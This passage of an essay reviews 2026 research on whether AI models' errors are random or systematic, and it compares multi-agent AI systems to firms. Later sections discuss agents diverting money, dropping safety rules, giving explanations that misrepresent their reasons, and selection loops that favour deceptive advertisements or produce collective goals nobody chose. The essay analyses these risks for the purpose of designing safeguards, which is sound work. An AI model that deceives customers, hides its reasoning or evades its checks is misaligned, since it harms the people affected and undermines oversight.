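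Sohl-Dickstein suggested that internal rules might let organizations direct many people toward a goal more coherently than individuals could alone. If so, AI developers might do better to build frameworks for many models than to make each model more powerful. The survey can't settle this, since it is hard to rank a person against a company. Real firms give the idea partial support, because structure can create inconsistency as well as remove it. A common hurdle rate can make divisions consistent with one another, but the airline's departments made sensible choices that didn't fit together, and the majority votes of three directors can be circular even when each director's preferences are consistent.

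### Two kinds of error

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) measured AI models' errors instead of relying on people's opinions of the models. It divided a model's errors into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, how much its answers scatter around that average.

| Readings (kg) | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Variance's share |
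|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues called the share of the error due to variance "error incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar formula based on the probability of each answer.

The researchers usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times. The models date from 2025 and include Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Variance's share of the error rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because among answers to the same question, those that took longer than usual also had a higher share of variance, although they were about as accurate as the others. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, the larger ones had a lower share of variance on easy questions,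 but the same or a higher share on the hardest.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same, so variance made up a smaller share of the error. Suppose bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3. Variance then makes up 75% of the error. Averaging 30 answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and its share to 9%. The system is more accurate, but nearly all of its remaining error is bias. Averaging also works only when the system can undo or postpone its actions. For example, it can average 30 sales forecasts, but it can't send a customer 30 different replies and average the results.

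Hägele and colleagues think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### Does the ratio measure coherence?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the ratio is a poor measure of whether a model pursues a goal. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance rarely fails, but it scores as almost completely incoherent. Similarly, a chess program that wins 999 games and loses one through a random slip has only inconsistent failures, even though it tried to win all 1,000. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent.

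One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The team then revised its summary to make clear that it had studied only the makeup of errors. In response to the example of the nearly faultless model, the team argued that such a model would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because any unintended goal would vary from one run to the next. That argument is reasonable for goals that arise by accident, but the team acknowledged that it doesn't cover a harmful goal that training has rewarded.

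Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem in the calculation itself. A model that answers a question correctly eight times out of nine scores 1, because the formula treats all of its error as variance, whereas a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. Over many questions, the score is roughly the number of times a model departs from its usual answer, divided by its number of errors.

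A model can therefore score as less coherent because it has improved. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The weaker one gets each of five questions right eight times out of ten, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five. It departs from its usual answers 10 times and makes 60 errors, so its ratio is 17%. The stronger one gets each of five questions right nine times out of ten and the rest right every time. It departs from its usual answers five times, and those are its only errors, so its ratio is 100%.

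Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original multiple-choice data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. In all three model families they examined, the largest model was less inconsistent than the smallest by each of these measures. The finding about long reasoning seems more reliable, because the flaw raises the ratio when models get more answers right, and they got fewer right on the questions that took longest.

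### Are newer models still inconsistent?

Newer models are often very consistent on short, clear-cut questions. Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The questions were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions. Models retrained on narrow data, such as insecure computer code, contradicted themselves far more often. Consistency on such clear-cut questions doesn't prove that a model is coherent in general.

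In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 preferred the sure option once it reached about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 chose almost exactly as if it were maximizing the average number of tokens. Rewording the question hardly affected the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. But the sure amount at which Claude Opus 5 switched away from the gamble moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

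Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average, which doesn't depend on the wording. Their more realistic scenarios led them to the broader, tentative conclusion that models are stable when the situation lets them settle on one rule. In those scenarios, answers varied with the wording when it was unclear whether to maximize a quantity or be careful, but hardly varied when the scenario stated a firm consequence, such as a bridge closing if a result fell below a certain level. In Simon's terms, an organization could make a model more consistent by supplying the missing decision premise.

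Preferences are less orderly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable ones had fewer preference cycles, though this may be partly because some weak models favored options based on their position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a single ranking plus random noise could not explain any tested model's choices. One model may therefore resemble the crowd of snack buyers whose combined choices looked inconsistent because people had different fixed rankings.

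Models still produce varied results when they repeat long tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that scores changed between runs on 18% to 46% of 50 tasks, depending on the model. The model with the highest rate varied on only 25% of the tasks in a separate set of runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Many errors are also systematic. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed paths in images and answered with a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, though such matches would rarely happen by chance.

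In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) drew a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. They asked models each question about two sets of mortgage documents and found that the models were 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get the second set wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. But guessing can produce such ratios too. If a model reliably answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and guesses the rest at random, it will be three times as likely to be wrong on the second version after being wrong on the first.

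### What procedure can correct

Procedure can remove much of the random variation in a model's results if someone can recognize a good result. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had models attempt difficult programming tasks five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on at least one attempt for 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only nine. A system would need a checker to identify the successful attempts, but with a perfect one it could have completed all 47 tasks using the same inconsistent model.

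A steady total is easier to achieve. Claude Fable 5.1's results varied more within each task than any other model's, but its overall score was the steadiest because good and bad attempts on different tasks offset each other. That helps a customer who cares only about the total, but not one who needs the parts to fit together, since one attempt may build 26-inch wheels and another may build frames for 28-inch wheels.

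Averaging wouldn't remove systematic differences between roles. Graham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Filip Trhlik and others, which found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its current task. Copies of one model in different departments might therefore make different tradeoffs, as the bicycle company's two plant managers did. A common spending ceiling enforced by software would remove that difference.

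*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects to this approach. It describes how developers surround a variable model with checks, logs and human review, and argues that a model that needs such an "exoskeleton" is the wrong basis for consequential decisions. The same argument would rule out relying on bank employees for such decisions, since banks surround them with audits and approval limits. The objection is stronger where checks are poor or mistakes can't be reversed.

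Errors become harder to correct over time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that work for long periods, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a destructive loop and rarely recovered. An outside procedure could stop such a run and restart it from an earlier record, but it couldn't cancel orders that suppliers had already shipped.

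### A goal that no part has

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. Any behavior would be rational for a group that valued all outcomes equally, so the paper also requires an agent's behavior to change with its circumstances.

Their main example is a common AI design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Similarly, the bicycle company might pay an analyst only for accurate profit forecasts and tell a manager only to choose the product with the highest forecast. Neither tries to maximize profit, but together they maximize it if the forecasts are good. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that one can faithfully describe such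 a pair as a single agent that pursues the reward.

This example supports the argument from firms better than the survey does, because it identifies the structure that produces the goal. But the example is much simpler than a firm. Its two parts were designed to fit together, and neither gains by misleading the other.

### Structure as a safeguard

A firm-like system could be safer than one powerful model because people can divide its powers and read its instructions. Suppose the bicycle company lets one agent choose suppliers, another approve contracts and a third make payments. To divert money, the purchasing agent would need the second to approve the contract and the third to make the payment, and their messages would leave a record. A person could also change an approval rule without retraining any model.

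However, copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and a record of messages doesn't necessarily show why an agent acted. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites experiments in which models' explanations misrepresented what had influenced their answers.

The system can also lose the instructions meant to restrain it. *The Horizon Gap* warns that when software shortens an agent's history to save space, it may drop safety rules that haven't come up recently. An agent told never to ship frames that fail inspection might process 1,000 good frames, receive a summary without that rule, and then ship the first bad one.

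### Structure as a source of danger

The same structure could give a system a lasting aim that nobody chose. Suppose the bicycle company's agents write advertisements, and a program saves the ones that sell the most bicycles as examples for later agents. If misleading advertisements sell better, the program will save them and later agents will copy them, even though nobody told any agent to mislead customers. The saved examples and the selection rule will still favor deception even if the company replaces every model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this general kind of failure, in which a system's setup leads it to work toward the wrong goal.

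*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "emergent collective agency" for cases in which a population of agents develops abilities or goals that no single agent has. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) provides some experimental evidence that groups of models can organize themselves. In its experiments, changing the agents' prompts could turn a loosely connected group into one whose members took on complementary roles and worked toward a shared goal. The researchers were trying to produce such coordination, so the results don't show how often it would arise unintentionally.

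*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations could become group agents with aims distinct from those of their members, as List and Pettit argued human groups can. These corporations might also need fewer levels of management, since an AI chief executive could, in effect, talk to every employee. Faster communication would remove some of the delays and misunderstandings that make human firms incoherent, but also delays that now give people time to notice a bad plan.

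Developers therefore can't show that a system is safe by testing its models one at a time. In the advertising example, they could run the whole system, subtract returned bicycles from each advertisement's sales, and see whether the advertisements become more honest. If they do, the selection rule was probably the source of the problem, and the company can correct it in one place. Finding and correcting the source is harder when several departments' rules produce the result together, as with the airline's fares.
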